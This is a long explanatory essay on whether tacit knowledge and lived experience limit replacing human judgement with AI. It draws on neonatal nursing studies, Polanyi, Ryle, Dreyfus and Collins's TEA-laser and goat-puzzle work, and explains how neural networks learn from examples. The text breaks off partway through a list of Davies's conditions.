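# Tacit Knowledge and Lived Experience as Limits on Replacing Human Judgement with AI

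## What tacit knowledge and lived experience are, and what it means to replace a human judge

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses in acting or judging but cannot fully state. Lived experience is what someone knows from having been in a situation, such as illness, disability or poverty, rather than from reports of it. Both matter to arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), because AI systems learn mostly from records, and much of what people know may never have been recorded. Some writers hold that this limits how far a machine can replace a doctor, a survey respondent or a safety inspector. Others hold that machines learn from examples what no expert could have told them, or do the work well without that knowledge.

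### The neonatal nurses

Premature babies in intensive care are prone to sepsis, a life-threatening infection whose early signs are slight. In 1993 Crandall and Getchell-Reiter published a study of nurses who could tell that a baby was developing sepsis before blood tests came back positive. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that the nurses could not at first describe how they did it. When interviewers went through particular cases with them, the nurses identified the signs they had been responding to, including some not yet described in the nursing or medical literature. A few of these signs were the opposite of those seen in infected adults. Crandall and Gamblian confirmed the findings with nurses at a different hospital and turned them into a course for newcomers.

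Laboratory tests have not made the skill unnecessary. *Infection or contamination*, an eleven-year study at one neonatal unit, examined C-reactive protein, a common blood marker of infection. The marker rises slowly, and in some episodes that clinicians attributed to infection, it hardly rose at all.

*Problem detection* (Klein, Pliske and colleagues, 2004) includes one nurse's account of a case from this research. The nurse was supervising a trainee and, near the end of a shift, walked past a baby whose colour was off. The skin was mottled and the belly slightly rounded. The chart showed an unstable temperature, and a heel prick from several minutes earlier was still bleeding. When asked, the trainee said that the baby seemed kind of sleepy. The nurse went straight to the doctor, who started antibiotics and ordered cultures. The trainee had noticed the temperature dropping over four readings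 and had responded by turning up the heat in the incubator.

The temperature readings were explicit knowledge, meaning knowledge that someone has written down, or readily could write down, as facts, rules or instructions. The bleeding heel was unrecorded information, meaning a fact that is easy to state but missing from the data a machine receives. The nurse learned of it by looking at the baby, and the data for a program that had only the temperature chart would not have included it. The tacit part was the nurse's grasp, from the first glance, that these things belonged together and meant a sick baby. The trainee had most of the same facts, and Klein and colleagues think she could probably have told normal skin from abnormal, but she didn't recognize the pattern.

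Unrecorded information and tacit knowledge are easy to confuse, since in both cases the expert knows something that the computer does not, but they need different remedies. A hospital can record the bleeding heel by adding a line to a form or pointing a camera at the cot. An extra line on a form can't capture what the nurse noticed at first glance until somebody has worked out what the nurse was responding to.

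### Saying it with help

The interviewers used the critical decision method, which is based on the assumption that experts are poor at explaining themselves. The interviewer asks the expert for one real, difficult incident, and they build a timeline of it together. The interviewer marks the points where the expert's view of the situation changed, asks what information was available at each, and then asks hypothetical questions. The interviewer asks what the expert remembers noticing but avoids asking why the expert judged as he or she did, because people's accounts of their own reasons are unreliable. Because memory is also unreliable, Klein and colleagues treat the results as hypotheses rather than accurate histories. They add that turning a perception into a named cue often oversimplifies it.

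Gary Klein, the psychologist who helped to develop the method, met the same difficulty among firefighters. In a talk (*Insight*, 2011), he recalls asking a fire commander for the procedure manuals that supposedly settled every choice. "It's not written down. You just know," the commander said. Another commander insisted that a recent kitchen fire had involved no decisions at all. Klein asked why he had sent his crew into a burning house when they could have sprayed water through a back window. The commander readily explained that water from the back pushes the fire further into the house, so a crew goes in and drives it out, unless a neighbouring building might catch fire. He had never thought of this as a choice, and he explained his reasoning only because Klein asked a naive question.

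Such an account can come close to a set of rules. Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, used the same method to study how nurses recognise necrotizing enterocolitis, a bowel disease of premature babies that can kill and that at first looks like ordinary immature digestion. She interviewed 14 nurses whose managers had nominated them as experts and five with one to three years in intensive care. Each described a time when a suspicion of the disease proved right and, where she could, a false alarm and a missed case. Textbooks at the time tended to list the signs without separating early from late. From the interviews, Militello could set out how nurses respond to each. One or two early bowel signs, such as a growing girth, lead an experienced nurse to watch the baby closely. Two or more of them together with signs of infection usually lead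 her to notify a doctor or the charge nurse, so that feeding can stop while someone examines the baby. Any late sign, such as a hard or discoloured abdomen, calls for a doctor immediately.

Beginners can now read those rules, which no textbook had contained. But Militello found few differences between the experts and the newer nurses, perhaps because even the newer ones had at least two years of nursing experience, so it is hard to say how much of the list is specifically expert knowledge. She also did not test whether a beginner with the list catches the disease as early as an expert does. And one of the infection signs on the list is "look of the baby", so a reader would still have to learn at the cotside what that look is.

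Whether knowledge is tacit depends on what a person can say at a given time, so it can change. Michael Polanyi, the scientist and philosopher from whose work the term comes, granted in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that later study might discover how a cyclist keeps balance, but insisted that cyclists can ride without having discovered this. Kahneman and Klein go further and hold that the cues behind any truly skilled intuition must be "specifiable, at least in principle", even if the person using them doesn't know what they are. For example, a small child tells dogs from cats by real features that the child could not list.

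A conviction that someone cannot put into words is not always knowledge. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt strongly that he knew how each would perform. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but his feeling of knowing did not fade. Kahneman and Klein began their joint paper expecting to disagree about expert intuition, but they agreed that it should be trusted only when the setting is regular enough to offer valid cues and the person has had a proper chance to learn them. Neonatal wards meet both conditions fairly well and long-range political forecasting fails the first, but in both settings an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the intuition is right.

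### Lived experience and expertise

Knowledge is tacit if the person who has it can't state it, and lived if it comes from that person's own experience. The two overlap, but some lived knowledge is explicit. Someone who has used a wheelchair for twenty years can tell an architect that a door is too heavy. She may also know that the ramp ices over every January, which is not in any building survey. And she may sense within a minute that a place will be hard to get around, but be unable to say how she knows.

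Expertise is skill at a task. Where results are easy to score, as in chess, researchers can identify experts by their results; elsewhere, Kahneman and Klein note, they usually go by a record of success and the opinion of colleagues. The nurses could be good at spotting sepsis without having had it, because the test of their skill was whether the baby turned out to be ill. A parent who has spent six weeks beside an incubator may be unable to read a blood count and may have the medical facts wrong, yet knows what those weeks were like in a way that the best nurse on the ward does not. The parent's knowledge is narrower than it may seem, since another family's six weeks may have been nothing like theirs. Some people have both expertise and lived experience, such as a doctor who falls ill.

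Having lived through something can also give a person standing, which is the right to speak or decide for themselves or for a group. Standing is not a kind of knowledge, and it is different from being able to predict what the group would say.

### How a language model learns

Many of the systems now in dispute are language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers first train such a model on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) uses the example "The Eiffel Tower is in", where the most likely next word is "Paris". The model's predictions depend on a vast collection of numbers called weights. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the words that actually came next more probable. Developers don't enter rules about towers or cities. Earlier expert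 systems, such as Cyc, stored their rules in a form that programmers could often read. What a language model has learned is spread across its weights, and researchers need special tools to find any of it.

A model that only continues text is awkward to use as an assistant, so developers train it further to follow instructions. They can show it what they want in two ways.

When a model is trained on examples, people supply cases with their judgements, such as a question with a good answer or two answers with the preferred one marked. They do not have to explain their judgements. Training adjusts the model's weights until it tends to reproduce those judgements. When a model is trained on written criteria, someone first writes down what makes an answer good. A grader, often another model, scores the first model's answers against those criteria, and training favours answers that score well. Developers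 commonly combine the two methods.

The contrast also applies to other kinds of AI. Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?*, describe a factory that inspects the paint on car parts. The company has verdicts on thousands of past parts, and a model trained on these examples learns to accept or reject parts without anyone defining a defect. What the model learned may not apply to an unfamiliar part. The company can then state that scratches and missing paint count as defects, and use a model that can apply this rule.

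Examples seem the natural way to pass tacit knowledge to a machine because they require only a person who can judge, whereas written criteria require one who can also put the judgement into words. But an example contains only what somebody recorded. A model trained on temperature charts, each labelled with whether the baby proved to have sepsis, would have no data on a bleeding heel. A model may also learn the wrong thing from its examples. Budding describes an image classifier that seemed to recognise horses very well until researchers found that it was relying on a watermark, which appeared on every horse picture in its training data. The test pictures came from the same collection, so the score did not reveal the problem. Written criteria fail differently, by leaving out what nobody thought to write or by referring to something, like the look of the baby, that the words do not convey.

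### Three jobs

Substitution means using an AI system in place of a human judge, respondent or overseer rather than alongside one, though in practice there are degrees. Marx and colleagues distinguish between work that a person owns, with AI helping only on request if at all, work that the person and the system share, and work that the system mostly does by itself. The same task can move between these arrangements. In the paint shop they describe, the system runs alone on familiar parts, and a human checks its results when a new part comes in.

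Deciding is the oldest of the jobs in question. Hospitals already build rules and algorithms into their record systems to catch sepsis early, and *Computerized Clinical Decision Support Systems for the Early Detection of Sepsis* (Ackermann, Baker and colleagues, 2022) reviews those meant for newborns, children and mothers. An alarm that sends a nurse to check on a baby works alongside the nurse. It would replace the nurse's judgement if the hospital stopped asking nurses for their view and let the alarm alone determine who gets antibiotics.

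An AI system can also represent a population. Suppose the hospital wants to know what parents think of its visiting rules. It could survey two hundred parents, or it could tell a language model to answer as two hundred different parents and then count the replies. Researchers call each of these imitated parents a simulated respondent. The knowledge needed here is mainly lived experience, and there may be no later result, such as a blood test, to show who was right.

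Oversight means checking an AI system's output or conduct, with the ability to notice errors and the power to correct or stop it. Another nurse quoted by Klein and colleagues did this with a much simpler device. A large newborn was pale, sweating and shaky, and seemed to the nurse to have low blood sugar. The test strip put the level somewhere between 45 and 90, and only a reading below 45 counted as critical. The nurse repeated the test several times, still didn't believe it, and asked a passing laboratory worker to run a proper one, which gave 25. This is the nurse's own account, given after the event, of a case that ended well; the same stubbornness with an accurate strip would have wasted time and blood. Still, it shows that an overseer needs a way to assess the case independently of the instrument, and enough skill to know when the two conflict.

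### Three claims

In the same talk, Klein worries about child protection agencies that are short of experienced staff and tempted to assess risk with checklists instead of judgement. He says a good caseworker may notice hostility or menace between parent and child that the checklist leaves out. Someone who agrees might conclude that no machine can replace the caseworker, but that claim could mean any of three things.

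The claim that tacit knowledge limits AI could mean that AI cannot, even in principle, have the caseworker's knowledge, because of what that knowledge is or what a machine is. Most of the arguments about this come from philosophers and sociologists, including Polanyi and Harry Collins. A current model's failure is only weak evidence for the claim. One clear success would refute it, but the two sides often disagree about what counts as having the knowledge. For example, the philosopher Martin Davies set out conditions for tacit knowledge and denied that neural networks meet them, while Budding adopts these conditions with some changes and argues that language models can meet them.

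It could mean, more modestly, that present systems do not have the knowledge. An experiment could test this by having the caseworkers and the system assess the same families and comparing how well they predict harm. The result would apply only to the systems tested and the information they received, and might not hold for the next release. If the system did poorly, the result would not show whether it had been unable to learn the pattern or had never received the facts.

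Or it could mean that AI should not stand in for people even if it has the knowledge to judge accurately. A family might be owed a decision by someone who can be held accountable for it. Parents might object to a simulation speaking for them, however well it predicts their replies. An agency that stopped using its caseworkers' judgement might find after some years that nobody there could tell when the system was wrong.

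The claim of principle implies the claim about present systems, but not the reverse. Neither claim settles whether to use the machine, because a system that lacks the nurse's knowledge might still find the infection in another way. The following sections sort the arguments by these three claims, since the same evidence can be decisive for one and irrelevant to another.

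## The case that some expertise cannot be put into a machine

The argument that a machine could never have the nurse's or the caseworker's knowledge starts from an account of what skill is. Michael Polanyi and the philosophers Gilbert Ryle and Hubert Dreyfus developed most of the argument between the 1940s and the 1970s, when putting knowledge into a computer usually meant writing it down as instructions. The sociologist Harry Collins added evidence from laboratories and has since extended the argument to language models.

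### Knowing more than one can tell

Polanyi held that we can know more than we can tell. For example, we can pick out a familiar face among a thousand people, but usually cannot say how. Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, explains this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. Someone who first uses a stick to feel their way in the dark notices jerks against their palm. With practice, they stop noticing the jerks and feel the tip of the stick touching a wall. They still rely on the jerks as clues, through what Polanyi calls subsidiary awareness, while their focal awareness is on the wall. Tacit knowing is the act of joining the clues into the thing they mean.

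On this view, lack of practice is only part of why experts explain themselves badly. Their clues work only while they are attending to something else, and listing the clues means attending to them directly. If the person with the stick attends to the palm again, they stop sensing the wall and feel only jerks. A pianist who concentrates on his fingers can find himself unable to play. The sepsis nurses did recover many of their clues with an interviewer's help, so the difficulty can be partly overcome.

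Polanyi also cites an experiment by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The participants soon showed signs of expecting the shock at the right syllables, but could not identify those syllables when asked. The psychologist Eriksen disputed the finding for several years before accepting it in 1960. Anticipating a shock is much simpler than making a diagnosis, and Polanyi says he would have relied on the experiment less if he had not already had richer evidence.

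Polanyi's larger claim is that all knowledge, including what people have written down, is "either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge". One of his examples is the rule for balancing a bicycle. To correct a lean of angle *a* at speed *v*, the rider must steer towards the lean along a curve whose radius *r* is proportional to *v*²/*a*. At twice the speed, the same lean calls for a curve with four times the radius. Nobody learns to ride by memorising this rule, because the rider still has to turn it into movements. Likewise, a learner who knows a driving manual by heart must still find the parts it describes and get the feel of using them. If Polanyi is right, even a complete manual would not remove the need for tacit knowledge, since someone would have to understand and apply it.

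Polanyi then turns to enthusiasts for cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, who hoped to generate thought and feeling in a computer. He objects that they assume mental processes consist of steps someone can identify explicitly. He adds that we would be right to deny thought and feeling to a machine "however perfectly" it reproduced the outward behaviour. No performance by a machine could therefore refute him. But this part of his argument also gives no reason to expect the machine to perform badly, so a hospital could accept it and still buy the sepsis alarm.

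### The regress

Ryle had already made a logical argument for the point about rules in a lecture of November 1945. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1946) attacks the belief that to act intelligently is to consult a truth in one's head and then act on it. He imagines a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all but still plays badly, because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. A further maxim about when to use the others would leave him with the same difficulty.

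Suppose every intelligent act required a person to consider a rule first. People can consider a rule well or badly, since they may pick the wrong one or misjudge what it requires. To consider it intelligently, they would first have to consider another rule, and so on without end, so no intelligent act could ever begin. People do act intelligently, so the supposition must be false. Ryle compares this regress to a world in which everyone must borrow money and nobody has any to lend. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, concludes only that people must be able to use at least some skills without instructions to guide them.

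Ryle thought skill could be described. He says it is always possible in principle to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed, and that logicians can extract a formula from good reasoning and teach it. But he argues that someone could know the formula and still reason badly. Militello's list of bowel signs, which includes the "look of the baby", fits this argument well.

The regress does not by itself rule out machines either. A computer's processor carries out an instruction because of how its circuits are built, so it needs no further instruction. The regress stops there, much as it stops in a person at some trained ability. But a program can still lack an instruction that fits the case at hand, and Dreyfus made this the centre of his attack on AI.

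### Seeing what matters

Dreyfus, who taught philosophy at Berkeley, published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972. He held that what is relevant already stands out to skilled people, so they do not search through the features of a situation and discard the irrelevant ones. A programmer who writes rules for driving, by contrast, must specify which features of the street count. A ball rolling into the road matters because a child may run after it, but a ball behind a fence doesn't matter unless the fence has a gap. Each exception requires more features and a rule about when those matter.

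With his brother Stuart, an operations researcher, he described how people come to see in this way. They set out the stages in a report supported by the US Air Force, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1980), *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition*. Instruction normally begins, as Dreyfus (2004), in *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, puts it, with the teacher breaking the task into "context-free features" that a beginner can recognise. A novice nurse follows a checklist of vital-sign thresholds. Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, describe the later stages:

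- An advanced beginner picks up patterns from repeated exposure, such as the sound of an engine under too much strain.
- A competent performer chooses a plan that makes some things matter and lets others drop away. A cook with several dishes to prepare arranges to have the cold salad ready before the hot pasta. At this stage people also start to care more about how things turn out.
- A proficient performer grasps at once what kind of situation it is, but still deliberates about what to do.
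- An expert in a familiar situation simply acts.

The Dreyfuses wrote that in normal conditions "experts don't solve problems and don't make decisions; they do what normally works". Similarly, a fire commander told Gary Klein that he had made no decisions at a kitchen fire. The Dreyfuses later added a sixth stage, mastery, for people who keep experimenting and sometimes change the field.

Explicit rules belong to the lowest stages of this model. If the model is right, a programmer who asks an expert for rules will probably get something close to what the expert learned as a beginner. Rousse and Scapini defend the model, but first they list its critics. The psychologist Fernand Gobet holds that experts rely on stored chunks and templates, which let them recognise patterns fast and choose which lines of play to search. He thinks the Dreyfuses badly underrate analysis. Philosophers such as Barbara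 Montero argue that conscious thought plays a larger part in expert action than the model allows. The dispute matters here because a programmer could build chunks, templates and search into a computer. The stages describe how skill feels to the person who has it, and two quite different mechanisms might feel the same.

### A laser nobody could build from paper

Collins looked for tacit knowledge in a setting where success was easy to check. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory, which he calls Origin, announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. No other group had got above about half that pressure. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed people at each.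 He later visited the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain.

The British scientists could read about the laser in news reports, a journal article of June 1970, preprints and internal reports. Collins (1974) reports in *The TEA Set* that nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or exchanges of staff. A single visit often wasn't enough, and people went back or rang again. Two respondents described failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

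The builders sometimes lacked only a small detail. Collins and Thorne (2026) return to the case in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* and describe a capacitor about the size of a car battery. Anyone working from the circuit diagram would naturally put it on the bench. The laser then failed because the wire to the top electrode was too long and had too much inductance, which resists rapid changes in current. People who had spent time with a successful group copied the way it mounted the capacitor upside down above the electrode, which kept the wire short. They could do this without knowing that inductance mattered.

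Written information could also mislead. One source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise, which one group found impossibly hard. Another group made a working laser with electrodes filed roughly from templates, and an American laboratory made one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

Scientists withheld some information deliberately, however. One told Collins that he never lied to visitors but did not tell them everything. A member of Origin said that an article always shows that you have done something but never includes enough for anyone else to do it. Facts withheld from rivals are explicit knowledge, because they could have been printed. Collins also allowed that someone might yet build the laser from published sources, and mentioned a new and unusually detailed article with scale drawings and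 part numbers. But an American laboratory that set out to follow the article began by telephoning its authors.

Sapphire provides another case besides the laser. Russian scientists measured the quality of sapphire, or how long a crystal rings, about twenty years before anyone in the West repeated the measurements in 1999. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, attributes at least part of the delay to tacit knowledge that had not been passed on. These studies are good evidence that text alone can fail to teach a skill, even to trained physicists. They do not show that the missing knowledge could never be written down, and someone did eventually write down the point about inductance.

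### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Collins accepted this, and in his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* he divided tacit knowledge into three kinds. The philosopher Charles Lowney describes and criticises this division (Lowney 2026, in *The Rise of the Machine*).

Relational tacit knowledge passes between people through contact, as from expert to apprentice, although further inquiry could make it explicit. The short wire is an example. Collins and Thorne add that science will always contain some of this knowledge, because scientists keep developing new techniques before anyone has worked out why they succeed. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as riding a bicycle. Collins regards the body as a kind of machine, so he sees no barrier in principle to explaining its skills or building a device that has them. He is more optimistic about machines on this point than Dreyfus was.

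Collective tacit knowledge is know-how that belongs to a community and that people learn only by taking part in it. Taber (2013), reviewing the book, reports Collins's image of individuals as parasites that feed on knowledge located in society. Collins and Thorne illustrate this kind of knowledge by comparing a salute with a greeting. Anyone who repeats the movements of a salute has saluted, but a greeting has to change with the company and the occasion, and the same words and gestures in the wrong setting may come across as a joke, an insult or a sign of madness. Similarly, a martial artist could win a bout by hitting the opponent with a baseball bat, but that would not be a right move, because the community decides which moves are right.

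Collins argues that machines lack this third kind because the right way to act depends on social context, which people learn to judge by living and talking with others, and machines do not share that life. His position is closer to a claim about present machines than to a proof that no machine could ever qualify. Lowney notes that Collins says "as yet", and that in 2018 he specified what would change his mind, including a machine that could pass a demanding Turing test, a conversation in which a judge tries to tell it from a person.

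### Goats after the apocalypse

In a *Synthese* paper from April 2026, Collins and Thorne apply this to language models. They begin with an earlier survey in which Collins sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper attacking the orthodox design of their detectors. A physics professor had written it, and one respondent called it "professionally done", but none of the physicists chose to study it further. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the journal's contributors mostly cited each other, and the paper looked like a typical crank's attack on relativity.

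Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgements during their training and in conversation within small, closed groups. Language models learn from text and take no part in those conversations, so they lack what they would need at the research front, where little has been written down yet. The example is less clear-cut than the argument, since the physicists stated most of their reasons, and a program could check whether an author has a track record. Collins and Thorne reply that nobody could say how much mutual citation is too much. They add that a filter based on what physicists usually cite would reject every radical new idea.

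For a direct comparison, they altered the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant chooses one of three boxes, knowing that one holds a car and the others hold goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to reveal a goat and offers the contestant the chance to switch. The contestant should switch, because the first box has a one-in-three chance of holding the car and the remaining box has a two-in-three chance. In 2023 the writer Colin Fraser had asked ChatGPT about a version with glass doors, and it recommended switching even though the contestant could see the car. About a year later it answered correctly.

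In Collins and Thorne's version of the Monty Hall problem, the players are survivors of an apocalypse. They gave it to 20 language models in April 2025, and all 20 recommended switching. Some answers mentioned the apocalypse, but only to add that it did not change the logic. Collins and Thorne also gave it to people, after explaining the original puzzle, and kept ten of the 14 replies. All ten considered that a survivor might prefer the goat, for milk or meat, in which case it is usually better to stick. One wrote, "It's about context, innit?" The four rejected replies included a "yes" with no explanation, the same answer the models gave, so ten out of ten slightly overstates how well people did, though the gap between them and the models is still wide.

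They write that models will probably handle the puzzle within a year or two of their paper being published and discussed, or sooner if developers insert the answer by hand. They explain the glass doors in the same way, arguing that "the intelligence is in the humans" because the models absorbed what people had written about the problem.

A later success on this puzzle would therefore tell us little, because either side could explain it. A better test would give today's models new puzzles that nobody has published. Collins and Thorne report something close to this. Collins tried a variant in which the doors were opaque but the goats defecated on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT handled it perfectly. They admit that how it did so "remains a puzzle". ChatGPT's success is hard to reconcile with their statement that models fail as soon as a question has no written discussion behind it.

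The knowledge needed for the apocalypse puzzle was also hardly tacit, since many books mention that goats give milk. The models failed to use that fact, which is closer to Dreyfus's complaint about relevance than to Collins's about communities. Collins and Thorne suggest another description, "overshadowing", in which a much-discussed problem makes a model overlook the details of a new one. When asked for the chance that an already dead cat would be alive after a day in a box with a nuclear isotope, GPT-4o answered 50 per cent, as if the question were about Schrödinger's cat.

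### What changes when machines learn from examples

Dreyfus claimed that computers would never drive cars, but cars now drive themselves through traffic to a chosen destination. According to Lowney, Dreyfus reasoned that computers require explicit instructions and that nobody can give such instructions for the skills driving depends on. He may still be right about the skills, since no one has written down all that a good driver knows, but he was wrong about computers, because a network trained on examples doesn't need explicit instructions. Collins made the same prediction because he thought driving in traffic takes social knowledge. He has to concede either that it takes less than he thought or that a machine can have enough of it. Lowney answers "Not really" to whether the two men were wrong, because they had identified real and important human skills. That defends their account of people,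 but their prediction about machines was still wrong.

Dreyfus's criticism of programs built from hand-written rules has held up better. He and his brother criticised the expert systems of the 1980s, and the history of Cyc, an attempt to write all of common sense into a database, supports their criticism. The computer scientist Peter Denning relies heavily on Cyc in his 2026 argument against Alan Turing's idea that intelligence can exist in software without a body. According to Holistic News' *When the Machine Speaks Well but Still Does Not Know*, the database held about 25 million entries after four decades and still had not produced systems that deserved the name "expert". Denning concludes that much expertise does not consist of statements. He lists five things that machine learning cannot capture: common sense, everyday dealings with people and the world, emotions and perception, practical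 skills, and knowledge rooted in culture and history. He argues that computers can process only what someone has put into a form they can recognise, and that tacit knowledge has no such form.

Cyc supports the first conclusion but not the second. A violinist who cannot explain how she plays can still be filmed and recorded, and the recordings are data. Ryle's regress leaves the same gap when critics use it against AI. It shows that rules alone cannot give a learner a skill, but a network trained on examples does not get its skill that way, and it does not use rules about chess or traffic when it runs. Lowney goes further and sees something like Polanyi's picture in such networks. Many inputs that mean little individually produce a joint result, through layers whose workings even the programmers can't readily put into words. He thinks Polanyi underestimated early work on these networks.

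Collins's 1974 paper also contains the beginnings of an argument against relying on examples. He considers the tacit rules for using the symbol *x* in algebra. Any attempt to write them out grows until it resembles a list of every use so far, and such a list cannot guide the next use. Training data has the same limitation. Verdicts on ten thousand painted car parts fit many different rules that would give different verdicts on the next part, and the existing verdicts don't determine which rule to use. A learner must already tend to generalise in one way rather than another. But apprentices and children face the same difficulty and still learn, so the argument can't show that examples are never enough. Experiments are needed to find out whether a given system generalises as the community does or relies on something else, like the classifier that identified horses by a watermark in the images.

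According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), Collins holds that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, is good at recognising patterns from precedents but does not acquire the social understanding on which intelligence depends. Yet he and Thorne can imagine placing a language model in a community of physicists to learn from their talk. They think it would still lack the broader apprenticeship that physicists have before they specialise, and they warn that unfiltered speech would be dangerous to train on. These obstacles are serious, but they concern what the machine has been exposed to.

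The most practical objection is that many skills leave little trace for a machine to learn from. Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Desk*, interviewed 12 scientists who do hands-on work, and one of the barriers they found was a belief that AI cannot match experts' tacit knowledge. In nuclear fusion research, people handle delicate fuel capsules partly by feel, which even video would not capture. The study recorded the scientists' beliefs about AI but did not test it. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, recalls a chemical plant that moved its operators into a central control room and then found that they had been relying on smells and changes in sound they noticed while walking around. Better sensors might supply some of this information.

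Rousse and Scapini, writing in June 2026, defend the Dreyfus model while accepting that AI now lets novices produce expert-level work without passing through its stages. They think expertise is turning into "orchestration", which means guiding an AI system, judging what it produces and answering for the result. They follow an accountant, "Maya", as she discovers what the tools can do, learns how far to rely on them and redesigns her work around them. In another case, a construction manager with fifteen years' experience watched a language model analyse a coordination problem and draft a reply in seconds. He objected, "That's not my voice. People will know I didn't write this."

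Rousse and Scapini assert that no algorithm can automate the judgement this takes. Cases like these illustrate the claim but don't test it. Rousse and Scapini also ask whether orchestration will last or is a stage on the way to fuller automation. Their second reason for keeping people in charge is that someone must vouch for the work and make amends when it goes wrong. That reason would hold even if the system's judgement were better than the manager's.

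## The case that machines learn what experts cannot say, or do well without it

Dreyfus expected computers to fail at skilled work because nobody could write the instructions. One reply is that a machine can learn from examples, so nobody has to write them. Another is that experts' unspoken judgement often predicts worse than a simple formula, so a machine loses little by lacking it. The two replies are in tension, since there is little point in copying experts whose judgement is poor. The evidence for each comes from different kinds of work.

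### Polanyi's paradox

In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), the economist David Autor gave the name "Polanyi's paradox" to Polanyi's remark that we know more than we can tell. He wanted to explain why computers had taken over so much bookkeeping and assembly-line work but had replaced few managers or cleaners. A programmer has to understand a task well enough to write down every step, but people cannot spell out how they crack an egg on the edge of a bowl, recognise a bird from a glimpse or write a persuasive paragraph. Autor concluded that the hardest tasks to automate were those requiring flexibility, judgement and common sense, whether they paid well or badly.

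Autor saw two ways around the paradox. Engineers can simplify the surroundings until the task needs hardly any judgement, as in warehouses laid out for robots, or they can have a machine infer the rules from examples. In 2014 he was unsure how far the second method would go. He pointed out that a toilet and a traffic cone both look a little like a chair, and that it takes some reasoning about the human body to see that the cone is unsuitable for sitting.

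### Learning a pattern that nobody has named

Suppose a hospital had ten thousand photographs of premature babies, each labelled with whether the baby turned out to have sepsis. To a computer, a photograph is a grid of numbers. A neural network multiplies these numbers by its weights and adds up the products in many small units. It then passes the results through further layers of units to produce a single number, the estimated probability of sepsis. The weights start out random, so the first estimates are useless.

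The training program compares each estimate with the baby's actual result and calculates an error, *L*, which is largest when the network was confident and wrong. For every weight *w*, it works out how much *L* would change if *w* changed slightly, and then moves the weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

new *w* = *w* − *η* × (∂*L*/∂*w*)

Here *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. The program repeats this for one batch of photographs after another. If mottled skin is more common among the sick babies, weights that make a unit respond to mottling keep reducing the error, and training strengthens them. If the pattern on the blanket is unrelated to illness, some photographs push the weights that respond to it up and others push them down, so the changes largely cancel out. The network can learn to use mottling without anyone telling it to, even if the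 programmers have never heard of it.

The layers also let a network learn combinations. A unit can be set up to give no output unless its inputs add up to more than a threshold. If mottling and a rounded belly each contribute 1, a unit with a threshold of 1.5 responds only to a baby with both. Training can produce such a unit by the same small steps. This is a crude version of what the experienced nurse grasped and the trainee missed, that several slight signs belonged together. Engineers check whether the network has learned anything general by testing it on babies whose photographs they kept out of training, though a network that relies on a shortcut like the horse watermark can still pass.

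### Machines that cannot explain themselves

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati accepts that machines got past Polanyi's obstacle by learning from examples, but he worries about the consequences. In a 2021 column for Communications of the ACM, he says AI developed in almost the reverse order to a baby. Programs played chess and reasoned like textbooks long before any could reliably recognise a face, because people could state the rules of chess but not how they recognise faces. Machines caught up on such tasks only once the internet supplied plenty of labelled pictures and recordings.

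But a system that works out its own representations from raw data may reason in ways that people cannot follow, which is the difficulty Polanyi found with human experts. Kambhampati cites a commercially approved system for detecting melanoma that gave wrong answers for harmless moles with surgical pen marks next to them. Any dermatologist could have explained that the ink was irrelevant, but a system that learns only from examples cannot use such advice. He thinks developers should give machines the explicit knowledge that people already have, and he criticizes researchers for having a program learn Rubik's cube from billions of examples when the puzzle's rules are simple. *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* (2021), which he wrote with colleagues, considers using symbols that people can read as a common language between people and AI systems, whatever the systems use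 internally.

Language models complicate this history because they are trained on so much of what people have written down. In *Avenging Polanyi's Revenge*, a workshop talk, Kambhampati suggests that these models could reverse the move from explicit to tacit tasks, but he stresses that their answers come with no guarantees. A hospital could still accept an unexplained verdict if the system had a good record on similar cases. An overseer who cannot follow the system's reasons would have a harder time, because they could only compare its verdict with an independent one.

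### Can a language model have tacit knowledge?

Budding argues that it can, in a sense that the philosopher Martin Davies defined in 1990. Davies was looking for something between a rule that a system stores in readable form and a rule that its behaviour merely happens to fit. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule, on his account, if a structure inside it does the work that the rule describes. He set three conditions:

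- Semantic description: the system's inputs and outputs stand for something. Sentences about the Eiffel Tower and the answer "Paris" do.
- Causal systematicity: one internal mechanism handles all the inputs that share a meaning. A system that had memorised a separate answer to every question about the tower would fail this condition.
- Syntactic structure: inputs with a shared meaning also share some internal property, which sends them to that mechanism.

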